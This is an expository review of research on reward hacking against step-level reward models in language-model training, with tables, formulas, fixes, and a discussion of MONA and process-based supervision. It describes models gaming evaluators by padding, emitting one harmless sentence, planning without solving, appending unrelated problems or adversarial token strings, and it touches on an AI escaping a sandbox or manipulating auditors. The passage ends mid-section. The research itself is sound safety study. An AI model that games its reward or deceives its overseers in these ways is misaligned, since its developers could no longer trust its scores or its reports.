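If a step model checks reasoning, its score should depend on whether the reasoning solves the problem. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by hiding the problem from the step model. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model averaged 64.4% on four sets of questions without any selection among solutions. When a small step model from Skywork picked the best of 16 solutions, the average rose to 66.5%. When the step model could not see the question, the average was still 66.1%, so most of the small gain remained.

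Scores changed more when Xu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the question or paired the solution with a different question. They conclude that reward models mostly check whether a text is consistent and follows a familiar pattern of reasoning. This conclusion may be slightly unfair, because a written solution usually restates the numbers and the goal, so a good human marker could also rank solutions fairly well without the question.

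They ran the same test on two reward models from one family, one trained on steps and the other on outcomes. Each chose among eight solutions from a small Llama model that averaged 24.8% without selection.

| What the evaluator saw | Outcome model | Step model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and solution | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| Solution only | 32.2% | 31.1% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 24.0% | 23.2% |

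The collapse with the wrong question is expected, because every solution is then wrong for the question shown and even a perfect evaluator would have no basis for choosing. The similarity between the two columns is more important. Training on steps did not make this evaluator depend on different things, and here it was slightly worse at choosing solutions than the outcome-trained evaluator.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) went further in *Reward Under Attack* and altered the solutions. They used GPT-4o to make thousands of changes, some only to the style and others to the logic. They recorded how the scores changed for two step models with 7 billion parameters, one from Skywork and one from Alibaba's Qwen team. The Skywork model estimates the chance that a solution will end up correct, while the Qwen model looks for the first error. Both give scores between 0 and 1.

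| Change | Average effect on Qwen's score | Average effect on Skywork's score |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Swap in an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |

Both models passed the style tests, an improvement on older outcome models that gave longer answers higher scores. They did worse on the logic tests. Skywork's model lowered a solution's score by only 0.15 points on average for an unfounded assumption. Qwen's model sharply lowered the scores of many such solutions but barely lowered those of a substantial share. The study is inconsistent about swapped questions. According to its discussion, Skywork's model reliably catches them and Qwen's largely misses them, but the averages slightly favor Qwen's.

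A string of 100 tokens found by gradient search raised the smaller Skywork model's average score for flawed solutions to new problems from 0.305 to 0.924. The string barely changed the larger Skywork model's scores and lowered Qwen's.

### Training against a step model

An altered solution shows that a weakness exists, but not that a model will find it during training. Tiwari and colleagues therefore trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American high-school math competition, using a step model's score as the only reward. The training method samples a group of solutions to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

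With the smaller Skywork model as the evaluator, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's model, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model answered every problem with a single sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no error, and because a solution's score was the score of its worst step, one harmless step was enough to earn the maximum score. The solutions of one or two steps that Snell and colleagues saw in beam search may be a milder version of the same exploit.

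The Skywork case is less obvious, because the trained model still wrote long solutions. Perhaps its reasoning had improved and simply wasn't good enough yet. To find out, Tiwari and colleagues had its solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 reworded without changing the mathematics. The average scores were:

- 0.246 for solutions from the model before training
- 0.641 for solutions from the trained model
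- 0.472 for the trained model's solutions after rewording

Training had raised the score by 0.395, and rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%. That share of the gain came from phrasing that the evaluator scored more highly. The other 57% survived the rewording but may not reflect better mathematics. It could include the effect of a more elaborate structure, for example. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered their scores by only about 0.02, which suggests that training produced text whose score depended unusually heavily on wording. This comparison is loose because the earlier tests used the larger Skywork model.

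The flat accuracy on AIME 2024 doesn't show that a better evaluator would have raised it. The test has 30 problems, so 3–4% is about one of them, and a model this small could solve very few from the start. Even a perfect evaluator would have had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. Tiwari and colleagues did not run the same training with an outcome model or with checked answers, which would have helped to settle this.

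The high scores are a failure regardless of how capable the trained model was. Skywork's score is supposed to estimate the chance of success, but it averaged more than 0.8 on solutions that were nearly all wrong. The experiment shows that ordinary training can expose large errors in these step models, but not whether an outcome model would have been easier or harder to fool.

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) report the same problem in *Linking Process to Outcome*. When they trained language models against several existing step-level reward models, the reward kept rising while accuracy declined. Their own reward model, which ties every step's score to the probability of a correct final answer, performed better.

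*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case outside problem solving, in which researchers trained a model to write critiques of answers. Part of its reward, the process reward, depended on how closely its critiques matched those of humans. At first the researchers measured how many of the human points the critiques covered, and the model wrote far too many critiques. They switched to a measure that also penalized irrelevant points. Late in training, the model began to repeat identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers then instructed the system comparing the critiques to check for repetition first.

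*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects that learned step models are as open to gaming as learned outcome models, and proposes fixed checks on steps instead, such as whether an operation's output has the declared type. Fluent prose can't influence such a check, but the check covers only what its designers wrote into it. For example, a rule that rejected only mistaken steps would also have accepted the empty sentence.

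### Step and outcome models under equal pressure

To find out whether step or outcome reward models are easier to exploit, researchers would need to build both from the same model and data, then search or train against them equally hard. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, reports that step models are often better at selecting solutions and guiding searches, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is less clear. Outcome rewards sometimes work better there, and step models can suffer severe reward hacking, possibly because they have too few labels and their scores are noisy.

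Several experiments on selection come close to the ideal, including the small-scale tests by Lightman and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt both kinds of evaluator on the same base models and data, then had each evaluator choose among 8 to 128 solutions to each of the 500 MATH problems.

| Base model | Evaluator | Best of 8 | Best of 32 | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Outcome | 51.6% | 51.8% | 49.2% |
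| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Step | 54.2% | 55.2% | 54.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Outcome | 47.4% | 44.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Step | 48.0% | 49.8% | 47.6% |

The share of problems with at least one correct solution among the candidates rose from 73.8% with 8 candidates to 90.2% with 128. Even so, the outcome models' choices got about two percentage points worse. The step models' choices hardly changed, so they resisted the extra search better but gained almost nothing from 16 times as many candidates. One point is only five problems, so no single figure is strong evidence, but the pattern agrees with what Lightman and colleagues saw on their easiest problems.

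The closest match for training is still the 2022 experiment by Uesato and colleagues. To train against the outcome model, they sampled 96 complete solutions to each problem, kept the highest-scoring one, and trained the language model to imitate the solutions they kept. To train against the step model, they sampled 96 candidates for each step and kept the highest-scoring one before moving on. Both methods required about the same amount of sampling, but a solution had around six steps, so the step model was exposed to about six times as many selections as the outcome model.

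The results were nearly identical: 12.9% final-answer error and 3.8% reasoning error with the step model, compared with 12.7% and 3.4% with the outcome model. When the trained models wrote a single answer with no selection, the one trained against the outcome model made fewer errors, 31.2% compared with 34.4%. Human raters checked the reasoning, and neither evaluator showed obvious signs of exploitation.

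That is mildly encouraging for step models, since theirs held up under the harder search, but there are reasons for caution. The researchers made the step model by lightly retraining the outcome model on the 1,560 labelled solutions, so the two were closely related. They also kept the model with the lowest final-answer error from five rounds of training, which would hide any decline in later rounds.

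*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) reports a longer test with a 9-billion-parameter agent that edits film trailers. The agent can inspect footage, check audio and run other tools before it submits its work. The researchers trained copies of the agent on the same 716 tasks for the same 50 updates. One copy learned only from the outcome score. Another also learned from a step score with a constant weight, for which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each of the agent's turns. A third started with the same step score, but the researchers reduced its weight to zero between updates 20 and 30.

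| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per task | Runs cut off before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome score only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Outcome score plus constant step score | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Outcome score plus fading step score | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

At first, the agent learned good habits from the step score, such as looking at the footage before cutting it. When the step score's weight stayed constant, the agent went on to overdo these habits, inspecting material and calling tools until it ran out of budget, often without submitting anything. After about update 30, the step score was still rising while the outcome score was falling. Each inspection may well have been sensible for an editor, so the evaluator could have judged many single turns correctly and still rewarded a useless run.

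Fading out the step score kept most of the early benefit. Nearly all of its advantage over outcome-only training came from the longest type of task, which involves sound and transitions and takes more than 60 turns. There the fading step score reached 0.293, compared with 0.201 for outcome-only training. Even the constant step score did better, at 0.239. Before training, about a third of the turns in these runs were bad and a sixth were good. An outcome score gives every turn in a run the same credit, so it can't distinguish the good turns from the bad ones.

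Every copy of the agent received the outcome score, so the comparison isn't quite between step and outcome judgements. Zhao and colleagues also measured success with the scoring they used for the outcome reward, so an agent that had learned to fool the outcome evaluator would appear to have improved. In two of the four types of task, though, the outcome score is a fixed comparison with the released trailer, which an agent has much less opportunity to exploit. In one of these, the agent chooses which shots to use. The untrained agent scored 0.657 on this task. Training with only the outcome score raised this to 0.821, but training with the constant step score as well lowered it to 0.482.

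## How step scores are combined into one reward

The film-trailer agent ran out of budget making inspections that an evaluator could reasonably approve one by one. Training combines such judgements into one reward, and the rule for combining them can reward bad work even when every judgement is right.

### Four rules and one solution

Suppose an evaluator scores each step of a solution between 0 and 1, and a five-step solution gets 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The 0.3 marks a mistake in the fourth step. A developer could combine the scores in at least four ways:

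- The sum adds the scores, which gives 3.5.
- The average divides the sum by the number of steps, which gives 0.7.
- The minimum keeps only the lowest score, 0.3.
- The difference rule rewards each step with the change from the previous score, starting from zero. The rewards are 0.9, −0.1, 0.1, −0.6 and 0.3. Everything but the last score cancels, so the total is 0.6.

Training could raise these totals without improving the mathematics. The model might add five empty remarks at the end, such as "Let us proceed carefully", which score 0.95 each because they contain no mistake. It might merge the third and fourth steps into one, which the evaluator scores 0.6. Or it might stop after the third step, before the mistake.

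| Version of the solution | Sum | Average | Minimum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 3.5 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 0.60 |
| Five empty remarks added | 8.25 | 0.83 | 0.3 | 0.95 |
| Steps three and four merged | 2.9 | 0.73 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Stopped after step three | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 | 0.90 |

Every rule rewards at least one of these changes, and the average rewards all three. Padding and stopping early can work even if the evaluator makes no mistakes, since the remarks are harmless and the first three steps are good. Merging works only if the evaluator judges the merged step generously. If it gave that step 0.3, the average would fall to 0.65 and the minimum would stay at 0.3. The position of the padding can also matter, because placing the same five remarks before the last step would leave the difference total at 0.6.

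Another common rule is to multiply the scores, which gives 0.12. Extra steps can never raise the product, but even good ones lower it slightly, so this rule favours short solutions.

The rule for combining step scores matters less when an evaluator uses it only to pick among finished solutions, because the rule didn't influence how the model wrote them. When the rule is used in training, the model learns to write solutions that score well under it.

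### Padding under summed scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, reported an early case of padding. (They are not the OpenAI group that measured how reward models fail under optimization pressure.) They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned 5 points and each step earned up to 1 point, depending on its score, so six high-scoring steps could earn more than a correct answer.

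When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93. It then continued with single words such as "ready" and "nothing", which scored only 0.12 and 0.13. Because the step scores were summed, these words still raised the total, which reached 146.42.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.9% |
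| Correct answers only | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and an outcome model's score | 30.6% |
| Correct answers and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Correct answers and clipped step scores | 30.3% |
| Correct answers and step-score differences | 30.7% |
| Correct answers, clipping and differences | 31.4% |

The figure for summed scores comes from the first of five passes through the training data, because accuracy was even worse in later passes. The outcome model neither helped nor hurt. It gave each solution a single score, so the language model had no step scores to accumulate.

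Clipping replaces each score r with min(r − η, 0), where η is a threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, the five steps of the solution score 0, 0, 0, −0.5 and −0.2. Empty remarks add nothing to the total. Stopping after the third step would still raise the total from −0.7 to 0, but it would lose the 5 points for a correct answer.

The difference remedy reverses the subtraction in the first table's difference rule. It subtracts the next step's score from the current one and drops the last step's score. In the example, the rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, which add up to the first step's score, 0.9. The total is 0.9 for all four versions of the solution, so padding, merging and stopping early don't raise it. The reward from any step onwards equals that step's score plus the reward for a correct answer, so later step scores can't add to the credit that step gets.

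Simpler fixes did worse. Gao and colleagues tried dividing the scores by the number of steps and, separately, deducting a fixed amount for each step. With either fix, the model could earn more for a correct solution by repeating its last sentence enough times. Rescaling the scores to a standard range kept accuracy at 29.7% for two passes through the data, but accuracy fell to 12.4% by the fifth.

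The two successful remedies, clipping and differences, mostly stopped the step scores from doing harm. Used together, they beat training on correct answers alone on five of six models, by less than one percentage point each. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, still lists both as remedies for repetition and excessive length.

### Planning without solving

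Summed scores can reward steps that look useful as well as padding, which is easy to recognize. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a step-level reward model on the PRM800K labels. They then used its scores, which could be negative, to train three Qwen2.5 models.

One solution from this training had three planning steps, then six calculation steps that ended in a wrong answer. Under the usual rule, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. The planning steps scored so highly that the first step received a credit of 2.54 despite the wrong answer. Training therefore made planning more likely and faulty calculation less likely.

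The model eventually learned to plan without solving the problem. When asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, it wrote seven titled steps about which identities to use, each of them reasonable advice. The last step was an instruction to add the results to get the final value, but the model had not calculated any results.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum. If w is the worst-scored step in a solution of n steps, the credit for step t is

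G_t = min(r_t, …, r_n) if t ≤ w, and G_t = 0 if t > w

In the five-step example, the first four steps each receive 0.3 and the fifth receives nothing. The steps before the mistake receive the same low score as the mistake because they led to it, and the step after it can't raise the minimum.

Existing training programs add up rewards, so the researchers changed the scores and left the programs alone. They multiplied each score by a weight that is largest for the lowest score:

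r_i* = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ exp(−r_j/T), summed over all steps j

The temperature T controls how close the sum of the new scores is to the true minimum. At the paper's setting of 0.1, the faulty fourth step gets 94% of the weight and the total is 0.320. Adding the five empty remarks raises the total only to 0.324.

When step scores were summed, training of the larger mathematics model collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the model's average accuracy on five sets of competition-level problems had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. Using the minimum step score instead kept training stable for more than 200 updates.

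| Training signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6% | 33.5% | 39.5% |
| Correct answers only | 43.8% | 40.6% | 48.3% |
| Step scores with the minimum | 45.6% | 40.3% | 49.3% |
| Minimum, plus answers to a tenth of the problems | 47.6% | 43.3% | 53.3% |

Training on the minimum step score worked about as well as training on checked answers, and reached the same accuracy with about 30% as many updates. Combining step scores with checked answers for 800 of the 8,000 problems gave the best results. For the larger mathematics model, however, most of the combination's five-point lead over checked answers alone came from one set of 40 problems, where accuracy was 82.5% instead of 60%. The leads for the other two models were smaller but depended less on that set.

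These figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they don't reflect what happened later. At about update 270, the model trained only on step scores, combined by taking the minimum, began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell sharply, and every run that relied only on step scores ended in reward hacking. The evaluator reads from left to right, so it scores a step without information about whether any mathematics will follow. The same weakness let a single harmless sentence earn full marks from Qwen's step model.

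Training compares each solution with a group average, and this baseline can itself create an exploit. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the baseline at every step, which penalized solutions with more steps even when their total reward was the same. Their program treated a blank line as the start of a new step, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote its whole solution as one step. Calculating the baseline per token, with a fixed maximum length, removed the incentive to do this.

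Training could still collapse when answers were checked. In one run that combined checked answers with doubled step scores, a few long, repetitive responses reached the right answer and earned the reward, and training collapsed five updates later. The researchers tried withholding the reward when a program detected repetition, but the model learned to repeat itself in different words. Their step-level reward model also failed to penalize the repetition, which its training data had not included.

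### Three formulas and three exploits

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried several formulas in *ScalePRM* with a more elaborate evaluator, a 14-billion-parameter language model that explained and judged each step, then gave an overall verdict on the answer. To train it without known answers, they had another model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on each step. They then used the evaluator to train a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

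The simplest reward was the evaluator's overall verdict, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The mathematics model learned to attempt the problem it was given, then add an unrelated problem that it could solve. In one case, it was asked how many minutes a walk took. It answered 2.5 instead of 204, then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½. The evaluator gave the whole response a score of 1.

The reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 rounds of training, while accuracy fell almost to zero. With an evaluator trained to give only an overall verdict, the same collapse happened at about round 400, so the evaluators that checked steps were easier to exploit here. The researchers solved the problem by rejecting any response that gave more than one answer or continued after the answer.

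They also tried giving the steps some weight of their own:

reward = 0.4 · k/n + 0.6 · y

Here, k is the number of steps judged correct, n is the number of steps, and y is the overall verdict. If two steps out of 19 are wrong, k/n is 0.89. Splitting the correct work into 20 more steps raises k/n to 0.95 without fixing either mistake. That adds only about 0.02 to the reward, but the training method compares the rewards of 16 solutions to each problem and divides the differences by their spread. When all 16 have the same verdict, small differences in k/n determine which ones training reinforces.

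The number of steps grew steadily. After 80 rounds, the model solved a problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270 rounds, it used 39, including separate steps stating that each number was written in base b. Both solutions reached the right answer, so the extra steps only made the solution longer.

A formula borrowed from earlier work led the model to put its whole solution in one step. Each step earned c/K, where c was +1 for a correct step and −1 for an incorrect one, and K was the number of steps. A ten-step solution with one mistake earns (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8 in total, whereas a solution written as a single step earns 1 if the evaluator accepts it. The evaluator tried to divide that step into parts, but it usually marked the first part correct, and the model got the reward.

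Combining the overall verdict with the format check gave the best result on the full set of six benchmarks, raising average accuracy from 34.5% to 47.4%, compared with 43.9% for training on correct answers. The evaluator judged every step, but the model received no separate reward for any of them, so it had nothing to gain by adding or removing steps. Most of the benefit came from the evaluators' written explanations. On a smaller set of three benchmarks, accuracy was 41.1% with evaluators trained to explain their step judgements, 34.0% with step judgements but no explanations, and 33.5% with an overall verdict alone.

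A more selective method rewarded correct steps in above-average solutions and penalized incorrect steps in below-average ones. It scored higher still on those three benchmarks, at 44.0%, though two of them have only 30 problems each. Without a penalty for extra steps, this method also produced longer and longer solutions. Rahman and colleagues found that the evaluator caught fewer of the mistakes as the solutions grew.

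Tying step rewards to a correct verdict doesn't always prevent padding. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, the model that repeated identical critiques earned its process reward only when it had also chosen the better of two answers:

reward = 1 + λ · (process reward) if the choice is right, and 0 if it is wrong

Because the weight λ was at most 1, repeating a critique could still increase the reward for a right choice. The researchers had first tested several measures of critique quality on 49 labelled examples. The most accurate was the share of human points that a critique covered, which agreed with the labels on 46 of them. Despite that accuracy, this kind of measure was easy to exploit in training. It led to far too many critiques, because extra points could raise the share but never lower it.

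### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

The difference rule has a longer history in reinforcement learning, where developers often add small rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point.

In an example from Klassen (2016), *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, an agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards it. Moving towards the goal and then back gains 2 − 1 = 1 point. With no limit on the number of moves, the agent can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal.

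Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that one form of bonus avoids this. The developer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to the next situation, s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

γ is the discount factor. If the potential rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, moving forward earns 3 points and moving back loses 3. Going forward and back again loses 2 points, as it did without the bonus.

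The proof is short when there is no discounting (γ = 1). The bonuses over a run of T steps are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If every final situation has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Every solution to the same problem gets the same adjustment, so whichever policy (the rule for choosing actions) was best remains best. With discounting, the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), which also reduces to −Φ(s₀) when the final potential is zero. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that this result requires the bonus to use the same discount factor as the rest of the reward and the final potential to be zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added reward may change the best policy, unless the developer can assume more about the task.

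The difference rule in the first table breaks the second condition because the final score remains in the total. Subtracting that score at the end would make the total zero for all four versions of the solution. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026), the differences add up to the reward model's score for the finished response, even though the formula divides that score among the steps.

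When both conditions hold, the evaluator can be badly wrong without changing the best policy. For example, giving high scores to empty remarks can't make padding the best policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds even if the potential is incorrect or developers revise it during training.

The same guarantee also prevents potential-based step scores from correcting a bad outcome reward, even when the step evaluator is good. If an agent can get the highest outcome score by fooling the outcome evaluator, doing so remains its best policy however low its step scores are. If there is no outcome reward, every solution earns the same total.

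Potential-based bonuses can still change how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a common family of learning algorithms, the bonuses have the same effect as starting the agent with different estimates of how valuable each situation is. Good estimates can greatly reduce the exploration needed, but poor ones can slow learning. An agent that has not finished learning may also continue to behave badly in ways that the best policy would not.

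Current language-model training meets the conditions only approximately. *TACO* (2026) rewards an agent for using a tool if the agent is more likely to answer correctly afterwards. This reward has the form of a potential difference, but training then normalizes the rewards across groups of runs, so the paper treats the theorem as support for the design rather than a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) makes a similar qualification. Its ideal reward would be positive for valid proof steps, negative at the first error and zero afterwards, but calculating it exactly requires knowing the true chance of success from each point.

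Some developers use ordinary bonuses instead. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated bonuses for each step can favour longer runs or delay the end of a task. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still give a worse run more total reward than a better one.

### Which exploits better arithmetic can repair

When an exploit would raise the reward even if the evaluator judged every step correctly, the combining rule is at fault. Such exploits include padding a sum with extra steps, planning without solving, splitting correct steps to raise k/n, and avoiding blank lines to escape a per-step baseline. Developers can fix all four by changing the arithmetic, and the experiments show that such fixes can keep training stable for much longer.

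Other exploits work only when the evaluator makes mistakes. In one, the evaluator accepts a solved matrix problem as the answer to a question about a walk. Banning text after the answer prevents this exploit, but the evaluator can still accept work that doesn't address the question. It can also reward reworded repetition or miss errors hidden in long solutions, and no method of combining step scores will reveal an error that the evaluator missed.

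The response "Thank you" is harder to classify. An evaluator asked only to look for errors is right to accept it. The mistake is in not also asking whether the response solves the problem. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by supplying correct answers to a tenth of the problems, and Rahman and colleagues by relying on an overall verdict. Both solutions bring back a judgement of the outcome.

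## Crediting each step only with its own judgement

In most of the training runs described so far, a step's credit depended partly on the scores of later steps. This is how agents learn to plan, but it also rewards an agent for an early step that makes the evaluator easier to fool later. Scoring every step does not by itself remove that incentive.

### Weak tests and easy programs

Farquhar and colleagues designed a task in which this happens. A language model first writes ten tests for a programming problem, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should return. It then writes the program. An evaluator rates the tests on whether their inputs are valid and their expected outputs correct, but not on how much of the problem they cover. The main reward for the program is the share of these tests it passes, and the rating of the tests counts for a tenth as much.

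Suppose the model can write either thorough tests or trivial ones, all of them correct, and its program would pass 60% of the thorough tests or all of the trivial ones. The credit for its choice of tests is then:

| How training credits the tests | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Their rating plus the program's reward | 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 | 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1 |
| The same, but the evaluator rates trivial tests at zero | 0.7 | 1.0 |
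| Their rating only | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Their rating only, and the evaluator rates trivial tests at zero | 0.1 | 0 |

In the second row, the evaluator penalizes the weak tests, but the agent still does better by writing them because the penalty of 0.1 is smaller than the later gain of 0.4. The developer could give the rating more weight, but would have to know how much the agent could later gain from a weak test. If training credits the tests only with their own rating, the evaluator just has to rate weak tests below better ones.

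Farquhar and colleagues define two kinds of reward hacking:

- In single-step reward hacking, a policy takes an undesired action and receives a high reward for it.
- In multi-step reward hacking, a policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps and achieves a high total reward, and at least two of those steps are needed together, with neither sufficient alone.

A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment that it could use to choose its next action. An hour of uninterrupted reasoning would therefore count as part of one step.

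The trivial tests are part of a multi-step hack. By themselves they earn no more than thorough tests would, and a program written to pass them would fail thorough tests. By contrast, the sentence that earned full marks from Qwen's step model was a single-step hack, because it needed no preparation.

Multi-step hacks are probably harder to detect, partly because an early action can lead to a situation that no evaluator has seen. Adding step scores doesn't remove the problem if the agent still learns from the total reward. The agent then has a reason to follow a process that both looks good and gets a high final reward, which may mean hiding whatever would look bad.

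### Auditing a step before anyone carries it out

Holden Karnofsky's version of process-based supervision prevents later results from rewarding earlier steps. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes reconstructs it with the example of an AI that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensors that some cars use to measure distances. Its first step might be to list the technical approaches and the parts each one needs. The procedure is roughly this:

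1. The AI thinks inside a closed environment. It can't send data to the internet or talk to anyone, though it may read a saved copy of the web.
2. It proposes one step in the real world. This can be a suggestion for people to carry out, or something a simple script can do immediately, such as sending a particular email.
3. In a small share of cases, the system stops at this point. Auditors judge how reasonable the proposal looks, perhaps by comparing it with other proposals the AI might have made, and nobody carries it out during the audit.
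4. Training uses that judgement to update only what the AI did since it completed the previous step.

Most proposals go ahead without an audit, so the AI can still work mostly on its own. The auditors don't need to follow its thinking. If it brainstorms for five hours in a way that no one can read and then proposes an email, they judge only the email. Stuhlmüller and Byun, by contrast, wanted to limit unreadable computation inside each component.

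The procedure addresses the risk that an AI acquires a little money or influence improperly, does better at its task as a result, and receives a higher reward because nobody noticed. Training would then encourage more of this behavior, and the AI would gradually become bolder and better at avoiding notice. In Karnofsky's version, the real-world results of an action never feed back into training, so they can't reinforce the action.

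During the thinking stage, an AI might still happen to get slightly outside its closed environment and write a better proposal because of what it found there. Training would then reinforce the escape. Byrnes considers this far-fetched and thinks ordinary computer security could prevent it, as long as the AI isn't already trying to get out.

Byrnes also accepts that the procedure trains the AI to make its proposals look better than they are. Its explanations to the auditors might become more elaborate, then manipulative, and then false wherever the auditors can't check them. Karnofsky replies that this habit isn't the sort that leads to an AI escaping human control, and Byrnes tentatively agrees. If they're right, the remaining failures would be less dangerous, but the auditors may still approve a lot of useless lidar research.

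### Leaving future rewards out of the objective

Farquhar and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In the comments below the team's own summary, *MONA Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025), Rohin Shah confirmed that MONA is the same idea Byrnes described. Shah thought he had got it from Paul Christiano, either directly or through a colleague.

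Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the reward for the present action plus the expected sum of discounted later rewards. Under MONA, the agent at step i should choose the action a_i that maximizes only

r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

This formula omits the sum over later steps, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to zero. Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the foresight approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The overseer estimates this without seeing what the action leads to. To train a neural network this way, the researchers split each recorded run into one-step episodes, add the approval if the reward doesn't already include it, and apply their usual training algorithm.

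Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways for an agent to take the future into account. In ordinary training, the algorithm learns which early actions lead to later rewards, whether or not anyone understands why they do. With foresight approval, an overseer judges in advance which actions look useful. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as the overseer understands why each step is useful. It might also carry out those plans faster or on a larger scale than any person could.

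Foresight approval can look a lot like the potential-based bonuses in the previous section, but unlike them, it can decide which action is best. Those bonuses cancel out over a complete run, so they can't change which policy is best. An agent trained with MONA gets no credit for later bonuses, so nothing cancels the one it gets now. A good overseer can therefore steer the agent away from a flawed outcome reward, but a bad one can steer it towards something worse.

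Farquhar and colleagues also proved a theorem about what each kind of agent has a reason to influence. They draw the task as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each action, state and reward to whatever it affects. An agent has a "control incentive" on some part of the diagram if it could get more reward by controlling that part directly. By an earlier result, an agent has this incentive exactly when a path runs from its action, through that part, to a reward that counts towards the action.

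For ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward counts, and the diagram contains the path

a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → … → s_j → r_j

In this diagram, s_i is the state that the action directly affects. Every later state and reward lies on a path like this one, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them. Under MONA, the only rewards that count towards a_i are its immediate reward and approval. The agent has an incentive to control those two rewards and the state s_i that determines them, but not any later state or reward.

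In the programming task, the later reward for the program therefore gives the agent no incentive to write weak tests, even if it can predict that they would make the program easier to write. The agent still has an incentive to influence its approval, for instance by persuading a human rater that its tests will be useful. The theorem also requires approval to be independent of what happens later. In one experiment, the hacking returned when approval was computed by having another model finish the task.

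MONA removes the incentive to plan a multi-step hack, but an agent could still start one by accident if the first step looked like the best action on its own. Farquhar and colleagues think such accidents would be rare and much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for. However, they couldn't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of hack. Looking further ahead generally earns more reward, but they describe a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

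### The programming experiment

To test the method, Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, on the programming task. They used 649 problems for training and kept 500 for evaluation. Each problem came with 10 to 20 reliable tests that the model never saw. Gemini could already solve most problems of this kind, so the researchers left room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. They ran both methods ten times with different random seeds.

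The ordinary agent and the MONA agent received the same rewards for their tests and programs. They differed only in whether the program's reward also counted towards the tests.

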